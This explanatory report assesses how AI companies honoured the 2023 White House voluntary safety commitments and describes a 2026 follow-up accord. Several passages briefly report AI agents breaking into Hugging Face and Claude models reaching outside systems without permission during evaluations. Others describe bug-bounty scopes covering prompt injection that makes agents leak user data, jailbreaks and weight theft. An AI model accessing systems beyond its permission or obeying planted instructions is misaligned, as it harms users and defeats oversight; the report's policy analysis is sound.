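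The White House gave climate change, cancer and cyber threats only as examples of society's greatest problems, so the researchers also had to decide what else counts. They called Cohere's support for Aya, a project to build AI that works in many more languages, "highly commendable" but gave it no point, because they considered language access less fundamental than something like cancer treatment. People whose languages most AI models handle badly might well disagree.

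Anthropic's score of zero on pledge 8 is mostly fair, given what the company had published by the end of 2024. It has since started a programme that gives scientists free credits for its models, and that programme would have a good chance of earning a point under the study's rules.

### Training schemes

Eight of the sixteen signatories received the point for education and training. Among them, Amazon aimed to give AI skills training to 2 million people by 2025, IBM to train 2 million by 2026, and Adobe to help 30 million learners by 2030.

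These figures were goals, and the researchers gave points for the schemes without requiring results. That is fair for a promise to support education, but it means Adobe got credit for a scheme that had barely begun. A scheme's quality also made no difference, since a short online video and a year of teaching can each add one person to the total.

The researchers gave OpenAI the point for the free AI training it offers schoolteachers with the non-profit Common Sense Media. They denied it to Nvidia, whose training institute certifies educators, because Nvidia's scheme was not aimed at workers or the wider public. But OpenAI's course was not aimed at them either. The researchers also denied the point to Cohere, which has a free online university. That decision was more justified, because they judged that the university was meant for people who already had technical training.

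### Why no company got the citizens' point

The White House wanted companies to help citizens understand "the nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of AI. Wang and colleagues required a lasting programme that covered all four.

Several companies had consulted the public instead of teaching it. Anthropic had worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI system, and Meta had invited randomly chosen people to discuss how chatbots should behave. The researchers were right to leave these exercises out because, although a company can learn a lot from them, only the few people who take part can learn anything from the company.

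OpenAI came closest to earning the point, having set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund with Microsoft to support AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. The researchers refused the point because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact. That is too strict a reading of a press announcement, since anyone who teaches voters about AI-generated fakes is bound to discuss the technology's effects. In the study's entry for Microsoft, the researchers considered only the company's one-off series with Trevor Noah, not the fund.

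Awarding the points that were doubtfully refused, for Adobe's research, Anthropic's privacy work, Aya, Nvidia's certificates and the Societal Resilience Fund, would raise the averages only to 58% and 44%. The gap with the anniversary review would remain because Heikkilä graded the companies as a group, so impressive work by Google could make up for a company that had done little, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted evidence from every company on every part of the promise.

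### What the companies paid for

The White House set no spending target for either pledge. Some companies published amounts for particular projects.

| Project | Contributors | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, for research on the most capable models | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors | More than $10 million |
| Grants for research on controlling superhuman AI | OpenAI, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt | $10 million |
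| National AI Research Resource, a US government programme for researchers | Microsoft | $20 million in computing credits |
| National AI Research Resource | Nvidia | $30 million in computing and software |
| Water management projects | IBM | $30 million in technology and services |
| Societal Resilience Fund | Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million |

Almost four-fifths of this total is computing, software or services, and the companies estimated the value of these themselves. Such gifts cost the companies less than the same amount in cash, and they may turn researchers into future customers. They are still useful, because many academics can't afford the computing they need to study large models.

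The cash grants are small for companies of this size. The AI Safety Fund began with roughly an eighth of the $78 million that RAND cites as the cost of training GPT-4, and outside donors provided part of that. Small grants don't break the pledge, since the companies could also keep it through research by their own staff, but they make the fund weak evidence of a serious financial effort.

Google's AlphaFold 3 is also hard to classify because it has both public and commercial uses. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released the model in May 2024. It predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA and potential drugs. Scientists could use it for free through a website for non-commercial work, and Google released the code to academics that November. Isomorphic uses the model to develop drugs with pharmaceutical companies.

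AlphaFold 3 serves both the public and Google's commercial interests. Heikkilä counted it in the companies' favour, which seems right, since free access is clearly valuable to researchers even if others profit. Wang and colleagues did not have to decide whether it counted, because they gave Google the point for other work in healthcare and energy.

### Teams founded, cut and dissolved

How companies treat their own safety staff matters more than the money they give outsiders, and their record on it is mixed. Microsoft made its best-known cut before it signed the commitments. In March 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had once had about 30 members. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and its wider responsible AI staff grew after it signed.

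Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, four months after promising to put more effort into societal risks, according to The Information. Most of the team moved to the group that builds Meta's generative AI products. Meta could argue that they would have more influence there, but people who report to a product team may find it harder to object to its products.

Google's reorganisation fits pledge 7 better. In January 2024, Wired reported that Google had split up its Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles, and moved much of the work to trust and safety. Critics saw this as the loss of an internal watchdog. Yet Google got a point that most companies missed because its trust and safety team took part in such reviews. The scoring study could not reflect that another team had lost the same work.

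#### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI launched a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. This is OpenAI's best-known broken promise on safety research, but it was not one of the eight White House pledges, which were announced sixteen days later.

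OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised computing power.

If so, OpenAI broke a clear promise, but not necessarily pledge 7. That pledge required it only to advance safety research "generally", and it continued to publish some.

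#### OpenAI's reorganisations in 2026

OpenAI set up another team, Preparedness, in October 2023 to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI denied the report (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since both describe senior staff taking charge of separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin argued that no single team still had a view of all the risks, which matters if a model poses several dangers at once. Jain could still combine the findings, but outsiders can't tell how well that works.

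Jain had been interim head of safety systems only since July. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jain took over when Johannes Heidecke left after two years in the job. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

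This arrangement is sensible in one respect, because safety researchers who work closely with the people training a model can fix problems early, when changes are easy to make. But the same executive must also weigh research progress against warnings that might slow it down. If pledge 7 meant giving safety staff real authority, that authority depends heavily on one person under this arrangement.

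Individual researchers have also left in protest. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned within about a week in February and publicly warned about the risks. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three had accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

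Resignations are weak evidence about whether a company kept a pledge, since people leave large companies for many reasons and a departing researcher sees only part of what happens there. The dismissals are more worrying. OpenAI may have had good grounds for them, but other employees could conclude that criticism is risky, and a safety team is of little use if its members are afraid to disagree.

Most of these teams did not enforce rules against misuse, which is what "trust and safety" teams usually do, so OpenAI could close or reorganise them without breaking that part of pledge 7 as worded. The promise to advance safety research is more relevant, but a company can keep reorganising its teams without breaking it as long as some research continues.

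### Catastrophic risk and everyday harm

Some critics think the companies have been advancing the wrong kind of research. They argue that work on keeping advanced AI under control takes attention and money from addressing harms that people already suffer, such as a biased system rejecting their job application. Heikkilä reported this objection alongside the "very good" grade for pledge 7.

Some of the evidence fits the view that risks from advanced AI took priority over everyday harms. The AI Safety Fund and OpenAI's grants both supported research on the most capable models, present or future. Microsoft and Meta cut teams that dealt with ethics and everyday harms in the same year that OpenAI founded two teams to work on catastrophic risks. Adobe's work on fairness received no points in the scoring study.

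People who work on catastrophic risk reply that the two kinds of research don't have to compete. Red-teaming and interpretability can reveal prejudice in a model as well as dangerous knowledge, and the companies are rich enough to pay for both. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about AI as a threat to humanity remained just as concerned about its immediate harms. That is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show how companies divide their budgets.

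The signatories' publications about their models also count against the objection. Seven of the sixteen reported on effects such as bias, while only five reported evaluations of severe risks. The catastrophic-risk teams did not gain at the expense of the others either. OpenAI dissolved one of its two within a year and has at least broken up the work of the other. Leike's complaint was about products, and Meta moved its Responsible AI staff into a product group. Commercial pressure explains both sets of cuts better than rivalry between two kinds of safety research.

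## Whether the commitments changed what companies did

Google's ten-year project to map a piece of the human brain helped it keep pledge 8, but Google can't have started the project because of the pledge, which came later. A company can keep any of the pledges by continuing what it was already doing, so even a perfect record would not prove that the commitments had an effect.

The Biden administration expected the commitments to change what companies did. Good Morning America (2023) reported that the White House described the companies' steps as "pushing the envelope on what companies are doing". On a call with journalists, an official said more cautiously that the commitments would change the status quo in some cases, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

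### The view that little was new

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, assessed each pledge in *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?* (2023), published the day after the announcement. He judged the deal more symbolic than substantive because many of the promises described precautions the companies were already taking, such as red-teaming their models before release. He still thought it was a reasonable first step.

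*AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, made the same argument. Many established companies already paid outsiders to test their systems, and some published papers on the risks of their research. The article described every promise except watermarking as relatively easy to keep. It also suggested that companies may have signed in the hope of shaping the binding rules governments were drafting, or of reducing the pressure for them.

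Other critics expected no effect at all. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that "everything will continue on essentially as normal." In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said she suspected the promises were vague because the companies would not have agreed to anything firmer. She also guessed that Nvidia and IBM had not signed partly because they were less prone to hype about human-level AI. Both signed less than two months later, which fits the view that companies gave up little by signing.

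OpenAI's announcement partly supports the critics. In July 2023, the company wrote that it would "continue to pilot and refine" its governance practices, which is how a company describes work already under way. A year later, in the anniversary review, Bommasani still doubted how much of the companies' progress was due to the commitments.

The argument that companies were already doing what they pledged is strongest for the broadest promises and the largest companies. It is weaker where only some companies had a practice, or had it in a limited form. For example, OpenAI had brought in outside experts to test GPT-4, but under pledge 1, every signatory was to use independent experts for every major release.

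### Before and after 21 July 2023

The dates of particular measures give a rough test of the argument.

| Pledge | In place or announced before the first companies signed | New afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Outside testing of GPT-4; plans for the public test at DEF CON | Agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (August 2024) |
| 2. Sharing information | Partnership on AI, a forum for general good practice (2016) | Frontier Model Forum (July 2023) and its sharing agreement (March 2025) |
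| 3. Model weights | Little dated public evidence | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) |
| 4. Rewards for reporting flaws | OpenAI's bug bounty (April 2023); older bounties at Google and Microsoft | AI bounties at Microsoft and Google (October 2023); Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks (August 2024) |
| 5. Labelling | C2PA, with Adobe and Microsoft among its founders (2021) | Google's SynthID (August 2023); Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon on C2PA's steering committee (2024) |
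| 6. Public reports | Model cards (proposed by Google researchers in 2018); OpenAI's GPT-4 system card (March 2023) | Similar documents for newer models |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Large research departments; OpenAI's superalignment team (5 July 2023) | AI Safety Fund (October 2023) |
| 8. Social benefit | Research such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 and the Societal Resilience Fund (2024) |

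For pledges 6, 7 and 8, the measures companies took after signing mostly continued or extended earlier ones, as Roose and The Batch would have predicted. More of the measures under pledges 2, 4 and 5 were new. For pledge 3, it is impossible to tell which measures were new because the companies had published so little about their security before they signed. They also had a commercial reason to protect their model weights, as Fist pointed out in CNAS's commentary.

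The table may also understate the commitments' effect, because the White House had been pressing the companies for months before they signed. FedScoop reported that Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies in April 2023 and urged them to consider watermarks. In early May, an official told journalists that many companies were "stepping up", according to the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), and the administration then announced that leading developers would take part in the DEF CON test. Later that month, Google and Microsoft both said they would mark images from their AI generators. Some of what looked like existing practice in July may therefore have been a response to the same officials who negotiated the pledges.

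#### Bug bounties

Bug bounties make the best test because companies announce them publicly, with dates and rules. OpenAI launched its programme on 11 April 2023, offering between $200 and $20,000 per flaw (OpenAI, 2023). According to TechTarget, the rules excluded problems with a model's output unless they also affected the security of a service. OpenAI reasoned that such problems are not separate bugs that someone can simply fix.

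OpenAI therefore had a bounty before it signed pledge 4, but it didn't cover the "unsafe behaviors" the White House mentioned. If the pledge had strongly influenced OpenAI, the company should have closed that gap fairly soon. Stein-Perlman said it was still open a year later, although Wang and colleagues read the evidence differently. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026, 32 months after signing. It largely covers flaws in AI agents, which can browse the web and act for a user, such as when text planted by an attacker makes an agent leak the user's private data. The announcement doesn't mention the White House, and OpenAI's newer products explain the programme better than the pledge does.

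Google provides the strongest evidence that the commitments influenced a particular measure. When it extended its bug bounty to AI in October 2023, Google (2023) called the change one of the most important parts of its work to implement the White House commitments. The new rules rewarded people for showing how to extract sensitive training data, steal the exact weights of a confidential model, or use hidden instructions to alter a victim's account. Microsoft had started its own AI bounty a couple of weeks earlier, according to BetaNews' *Like Microsoft, Google wants your help to fix AI* (2023).

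Two competitors launched similar bounty programmes within weeks of each other, three months after promising them. They might have done it anyway, since both had released chatbots earlier that year and had older bounties to extend. Google also had an incentive to credit the White House, because doing so made an ordinary security decision look like a kept promise. Still, the pledge probably influenced at least the timing. It had less effect on the content, as Google continued to direct jailbreak reports to a separate feedback channel that paid nothing.

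Anthropic made a weaker claim about its bounty for universal jailbreaks, which paid up to $15,000. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* says the initiative "aligns with" the White House commitments and a code of conduct from the G7 group of wealthy democracies. The programme covered jailbreaks that many bounties excluded, but Anthropic was using it to test an unreleased safeguard system, so it had a practical reason to pay for attacks.

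Anthropic credited the commitments more directly for another step. It was trying out a process for disclosing model flaws responsibly with other AI developers, and wrote in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that the White House commitments had highlighted the importance of such a process.

#### The Forum, watermarks and government testing

Four companies launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the announcement, as Ee and O'Brien noted. Competitors are unlikely to have agreed on a new organisation that quickly, so they were probably planning it while they negotiated with the White House. Those plans may have influenced the promise to "establish or join a forum" as much as the other way round.

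The White House may still have made the Forum easier to set up and use. Ee and O'Brien thought public government backing might ease the companies' worries about antitrust law. A voluntary promise could plausibly change behaviour this way, by removing an obstacle for companies that already want to act. But the legal work on the Forum's sharing agreement still took about a year, so the backing didn't remove the obstacle entirely.

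The companies built new watermarking tools after signing, but these are hard to credit to the commitments because there was also pressure from elsewhere. China had required labels on generated media since January 2023, and the European Parliament had passed its draft of the AI Act that June. The companies also had their own reasons to want to recognise what their models had made. By 2026, when OpenAI and Meta released public detectors, legal deadlines in Europe and California were a more immediate reason to act than a promise made three years earlier.

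The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024 are less closely connected to the commitments. The institute did not exist when the companies made their promises, and pledge 1 does not mention government testers. Both agreements fit pledge 2, but only two of the sixteen signatories had signed such an agreement by the end of 2024. If the pledge had been the main cause, more companies would probably have signed one.

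### Why early signatories scored higher

In the scoring study, the companies that signed in July 2023 average 69%, and those that signed in September average 45%. The gap is wider between members of the Frontier Model Forum (74%) and the other ten companies (41%). The companies most involved in the commitments score highest, as one might expect if the commitments changed behaviour.

But these are largely the same gap, because the Forum's six members are also six of the seven July signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Its result suggests that signing early did little by itself, though it is only one company and it lost most of its staff in 2024. The Forum's members also received two points each for belonging to it. Without those points they would average 68%, still far ahead of the others.

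Wang and colleagues suggested that the first group did better because its business practices already matched the commitments more closely. They thought this more likely than an advantage from having more time to publish evidence, since the groups signed only 53 days apart and both had more than fifteen months before the cut-off.

The commitments were worked out with companies that build and sell large models, so they were likely to suit those companies better than Adobe or Palantir. The four companies whose chief executives met Biden and Harris in May 2023, before the talks on the commitments, later took the top four places in the study. Size alone doesn't explain the scores, since Apple and Nvidia are among the largest companies in the world and scored 13% and 50%.

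The commitments and Forum membership could also have produced this pattern by influencing what companies did. The July signatories made their promises beside the president and attracted most of the press attention, so they had more to lose by ignoring those promises. According to Wang and colleagues, the Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. Its members may also have learned from one another.

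The scores describe companies only at the end of 2024, so they can't separate these explanations. A company that rose from 40% to 70% after signing would score the same as one that had been at 70% all along. The low scores are slightly more informative. The September signatories had the most room to improve, yet fifteen months later they could show evidence of less than half of what the study looked for. Some did act in that time, including Stability AI, which set up a red-teaming programme, but the commitments don't seem to have greatly changed what the companies did as a group.

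### The strongest evidence of influence

The commitments may have mattered more for what governments and critics did next than for any single company's practices. Brandie Nonnecke made an early case for such effects. She expected little from the agreement when she spoke to Tech Brew, but days later she argued in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (Nonnecke, 2023) that it might be the strongest step available in a country where Congress rarely agrees on technology laws.

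One of Nonnecke's reasons was that a US law forcing companies to publish information can violate their right to free speech. A court had struck down a Maryland law on these grounds because it required online platforms to disclose details of the political advertisements they carried. Companies that volunteer information avoid this problem. Nonnecke also expected the testing and reporting to produce documents that the FTC could use as evidence against a company that misled consumers.

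She was too optimistic about some details. She wrote that the companies had promised tools to give auditors and researchers access to data and models, but the tools in pledge 5 are for recognising AI-generated content. Her broader point is sound, because the commitments gave competitors a common list of what a responsible AI company was supposed to do. Going without a bug bounty for AI had been a business choice before July 2023, but afterwards a signatory without one had to explain how that fit with its promise.

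#### The executive order and later pledges

Biden's executive order of October 2023 made several of the same ideas mandatory. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government what their red-teaming had found (pledge 1) and how they protected their weights (pledge 3). It also told officials to develop guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

The commitments contributed to Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, although the administration was already drafting the order when it announced them. Because leading companies had publicly accepted a version of the order's ideas, it was harder for them to call those ideas unworkable. The effect was short-lived in the United States because Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

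Other governments followed with similar commitments, but more slowly than the White House hoped. In July 2023, Michael Depp of CNAS found it conspicuous that none of the twenty countries the White House had consulted had issued their own. Canada published a voluntary code for generative AI in September, and the G7 followed in October with a code of eleven commitments, the sixth of which covers the security of model weights. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, including nine that had already signed the White House document.

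Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told FedScoop that the commitments created "a model for other governments to follow", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, hoped they would inform an international code of conduct. The commitments probably contributed to the G7's work on AI, but the G7 had begun that work in May 2023, two months before the White House announcement.

These later pledges also make it harder to trace the influence of the first. In March 2025 Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the removal, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them (People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025)). The July 2026 version of Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments groups its safety measures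 by subject and lists the related promises beside each group, mostly the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and other later pledges. Anthropic acknowledges that the frameworks overlap considerably. A company that tests a model today may be keeping several promises and obeying California's law at once, and even its own staff might struggle to say which of these prompted the test.

#### A standard for critics

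The commitments also gave outsiders something to hold companies to. Warner used them to ask for similar protections on weaker models, and Transformer built its criticism of Microsoft and Meta around a test that the White House had named. Because Meta had agreed in pledge 1 to consider self-replication, it had to explain why it had left it out when a journalist asked. Without the pledge, testing for self-replication would have been one possible precaution among many.

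Companies that changed their behaviour in response to the commitments are harder to find. Wang and colleagues still found no evidence of self-replication tests at Microsoft or Meta by the end of 2024, and the commitments did not prevent the disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 in spring 2025. Public criticism put pressure on the companies, but nobody enforced the commitments, so each company could decide how much weight to give that criticism.

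### The comparison that would settle it

To measure the effect of the commitments, a researcher would need to score similar companies that did and did not sign, both before and after July 2023. The estimate would be the signatories' improvement minus the improvement of the others:

effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (non-signatories after − non-signatories before)

Suppose the signatories' score on the study's thirty questions rose from 40% to 60% while comparable companies' score rose from 30% to 45%. Of the signatories' 20-point gain, 15 points would probably have come anyway, from new products, customer demands or fear of regulation, and the commitments would account for about five. The scoring study gives only one of these four scores, the signatories' final one.

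Two published studies allow a partial comparison with companies that never signed, but only for the period after the commitments were made. In the Maastricht test of image generators, all five products from signatories put machine-readable marks on their images, compared with 14 of the other 45. This gap may overstate the effect of the commitments, because many of the other products were apps built on someone else's model, and at least three of the systems that marked images from their provider's own model came from companies that hadn't signed.

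The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows even less sign of an effect. In its 2025 edition, the six signatories it covers average 48 points and the seven other companies about 35. Without IBM's unusually high score, the signatories' average falls to 38. However, the index covers much more than the commitments do, so an effect limited to red-teaming or bug bounties would not show up in these averages.

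A better study would compare the signatories with similar companies that did not sign, but there are few. Mistral and xAI build large models and signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones. But both were founded in 2023 and had no models on the market when the first companies signed, so neither has a useful score from before the commitments. Midjourney, which already had a popular image generator and never signed, would be a reasonable match for Stability AI on labelling.

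Researchers could reconstruct some of the earlier scores by using archived web pages to ask the same thirty questions about what each company had published by 20 July 2023. That would work for model cards and bug bounties but not for security, where only the companies know what changed, because a new web page might describe a practice that was years old. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report after about six months on what they have done for each commitment, partly to show what they would not have done otherwise.

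Even a well-designed comparison of companies that signed the commitments with companies that didn't could mislead. Companies that already planned to improve may have been more willing to sign, which would make the commitments look more effective than they were. Non-signers may also have copied the signers' practices, which would hide some of the commitments' influence.

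## What outsiders can verify, and how later pledges dealt with it

Wang and colleagues relied on what each company had chosen to publish, and so would a researcher who reconstructed the companies' earlier scores from archived web pages. This may not be a fair way to judge whether a company kept its promise.

### The argument over public documents

The companies made their promises in public, beside the president, and half of the pledges are listed under the heading "trust". Wang and colleagues think it is reasonable to judge the companies on public evidence because they made the promises publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency.

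The researchers also consider the method fair, because every company faces the same rule and can raise its score by publishing more. They released their search scripts and the sources they had collected, so a reader who disputes a score can check the evidence, which isn't possible when a company answers a journalist in private.

The companies have a good reply, because they promised to publish only the model reports in pledge 6, including the testing procedures mentioned in pledge 1. By scoring all eight pledges on public documents, the researchers in effect held the companies to a promise they had not made and learned of only afterwards. Some secrecy is also legitimate, especially about how a company guards its model weights.

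The method also favours companies that describe their work in detail. Anthropic's bug bounty outscored Cohere's largely because Anthropic described its programme more fully. The researchers' point about fairness doesn't solve this problem, because a company can still raise its score by publishing more without making anything safer.

Most of these objections would be much weaker if companies knew the rule before they signed. A government could tell them that it will count silence about a pledge as a failure to keep it, and list the few subjects on which they may stay silent, though the White House did neither in 2023.

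### Other ways of finding out

Reviewers have also questioned the companies, tested their products and listened to their staff. Hardly anyone has audited them against the pledges.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | What a company has told everyone | The company decides what to publish |
| Asking the company | Unpublished work, and gaps the company admits | The company can skip a question |
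| Testing the product | Whether a label or a reporting channel works | It can't reach what happened before release |
| Inside accounts | Rushed tests and ignored warnings | They are rare and often one-sided |
| Audit | Records and systems closed to the public | It depends on the auditor's access, independence and criteria |

#### Asking: the Brennan Center's letters

The Brennan Center wrote to signatories on 18 December 2024 and gave them about four weeks to reply. It asked them to describe the specific actions they had taken, with links where possible, and suggested that each company go through the numbered commitments one by one.

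Google did so, which makes it easy to see where its answers don't address the pledges. Under pledge 2, on sharing information about risks, it listed its signature on the Seoul commitments, a safety benchmark, jointly written guidance and a competition to find flaws in image generators. None of these involves privately warning a competitor or a government about a danger. Under pledge 3, it wrote that it stores its models on infrastructure where it "can apply" its security framework, and described an industry coalition. It didn't mention insider threats or limits on who can access the model weights, which are the most specific parts of the pledge.

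Amazon's reply was less direct. Schrantz (2025), who answered for the company twelve days after the deadline, wrote a general statement about responsible AI instead of addressing each pledge. The statement covers the encryption of customers' data but not the protection of Amazon's own model weights. Schrantz also wrote that Amazon had worked with other companies on ways to red-team its models for weapons risks and deception. Wang and colleagues had given Amazon no credit for outside testing.

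An omission from either company's answer is weak evidence that the company had done nothing. Google named no outside testers under pledge 1, although it had used some, and Amazon did not mention protecting model weights, although it had published enough on the subject to earn a point in the scoring study. Press and policy staff handled these requests and may not have known everything their colleagues had done.

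Admissions are more informative, such as Inflection's statement that it had no formal watermarking system. A company is unlikely to publish a web page about work it hasn't done, so asking it directly may be the only way to get an admission.

#### Testing and inside accounts

A company can't easily pass a product test just by writing well. Researchers examined image files for hidden labels, and Jones sent companies test reports about flaws, so both found out what happened when someone used the system. But such tests work mainly for pledges 4 and 5. An outsider can probe a released model for dangerous abilities, but the results don't show whether the company checked for them before launch.

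Employees can reveal that, as the whistleblower's account of GPT-4o did. A more recent example concerns the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

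Emails written at the time are better evidence than a former employee's memory, but outsiders see only the ones that someone leaked. Much of the inside evidence about these pledges comes from OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell whether other companies behaved better or their employees disclosed less.

#### Audit

An auditor with access to a company's systems could quickly answer questions that the other methods leave open, such as whether an insider-threat programme exists and how many people can copy the weights. The auditor could also examine secret security measures without revealing them to potential thieves.

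AI companies already undergo limited audits. Amazon told the Brennan Center that its cloud division had received accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Such certification covers a company's procedures, so it is useful evidence that the company is well organised but doesn't establish that a particular model is safe.

Auditors also need criteria to audit against. If a pledge uses vague wording such as "significant attention", an auditor would have to invent them, as Wang and colleagues did. And if only the company sees the findings, the public learns little beyond who did the audit.

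### Anthropic's page on its commitments

Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments is a good example of disclosure because readers can look up a promise and find the relevant work. Wang and colleagues had to search hundreds of documents to match promises to work for sixteen companies.

The company can also change the page whenever it likes. Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from its website in March 2025, and the change came to light because a watchdog group noticed it. Some headlines gave the impression that Anthropic had abandoned the commitments, but deleting them from the website didn't cancel them, and Anthropic said it remained committed to them.

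By July 2026 Anthropic's page referred mostly to later pledges, so anyone following the 2023 commitments has to work out which entries correspond to them. Anthropic could easily fix this by keeping dated copies of old versions and listing its changes. The page would still be the company's own account, which helps outsiders know where to look but doesn't confirm that the company did the work.

### Three recommendations

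Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that negotiate such commitments.

**Commitments should be precise.** A government should specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. In pledge 3, for example, the White House could have asked each company to run an insider-threat programme and publish the date of its latest outside review, which would have given thieves no useful information.

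**Governments should aim promises at the right companies.** They could write them for individual companies or for one layer of the supply chain, such as firms that train models. The researchers add that even a well-meaning company may struggle to keep a promise that depends on others, because voluntary measures seldom reorganise a whole supply chain. For example, OpenAI can mark an AI image but can't make a social network display the mark.

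**They should be open to public checking.** The researchers suggest that each company issue a report six months after signing, which for the first seven would have meant January 2024. Such reports would have made it much easier to tell whether a company had failed to act or had just not disclosed what it did. Because a company's report on itself is still only a claim, the researchers also want the disclosures to be verifiable.

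Wang and colleagues found that the Biden White House's 2024 voluntary commitments against image-based sexual abuse already included some of their own recommendations.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its wording, in which each company promises four layers of control:

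1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), especially around hacking and biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work;
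4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The part about breaking into other systems followed several embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems without permission during evaluations, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own testing incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

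#### How precise it is

The accord is more precise about how a company should organise itself than the 2023 commitments were. A journalist can much more easily find out whether Meta has hired an auditor than whether it has given "significant attention" to self-replication.

The accord is vaguer about what the controls must achieve. They have to be "robust", and the auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what each control is intended to do. If it designs a monitor to catch only the crudest hacking attempts, and the monitor does so, the auditor could report that the control works. Nonnecke complained in 2024 that the companies were setting the standards by which they would be judged. They still set them under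 the accord, though an outside auditor now checks whether they meet them.

#### Whom it covers

All six companies train large models, so the accord's promises suit them better than the 2023 commitments suited Palantir or Adobe. One of the six, xAI, never signed the 2023 commitments. But eleven of the sixteen earlier signatories did not sign the accord, including Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop their own models.

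The accord also covers a much narrower range of subjects. It doesn't deal with labels on AI images, bias, privacy or protecting children, so even an audit that found no faults would not check most of the promises listed under trust in 2023.

#### What the public will see

The accord's biggest improvement is that the companies agreed to an outside auditor. The 2023 signatories had promised no outside examination beyond the independent testers in pledge 1. However, the auditor reports to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish the results. They expect the four layers to give the public confidence in the technology, but the public may never see the findings meant to justify that confidence. The 2023 document was stronger on this point because pledge 6 required a public report on each major model.

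Trump sounded doubtful about outside inspection. According to Duball, he told reporters that the models were very complex and very hard for somebody to come and get into.

#### What happens if a company breaks it

The accord includes no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. The signatories acknowledged that turning the steps into law over time might make sense.

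Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. NPR noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. By contrast, Londono (2026) said in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the accord was in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation but left other questions unanswered.

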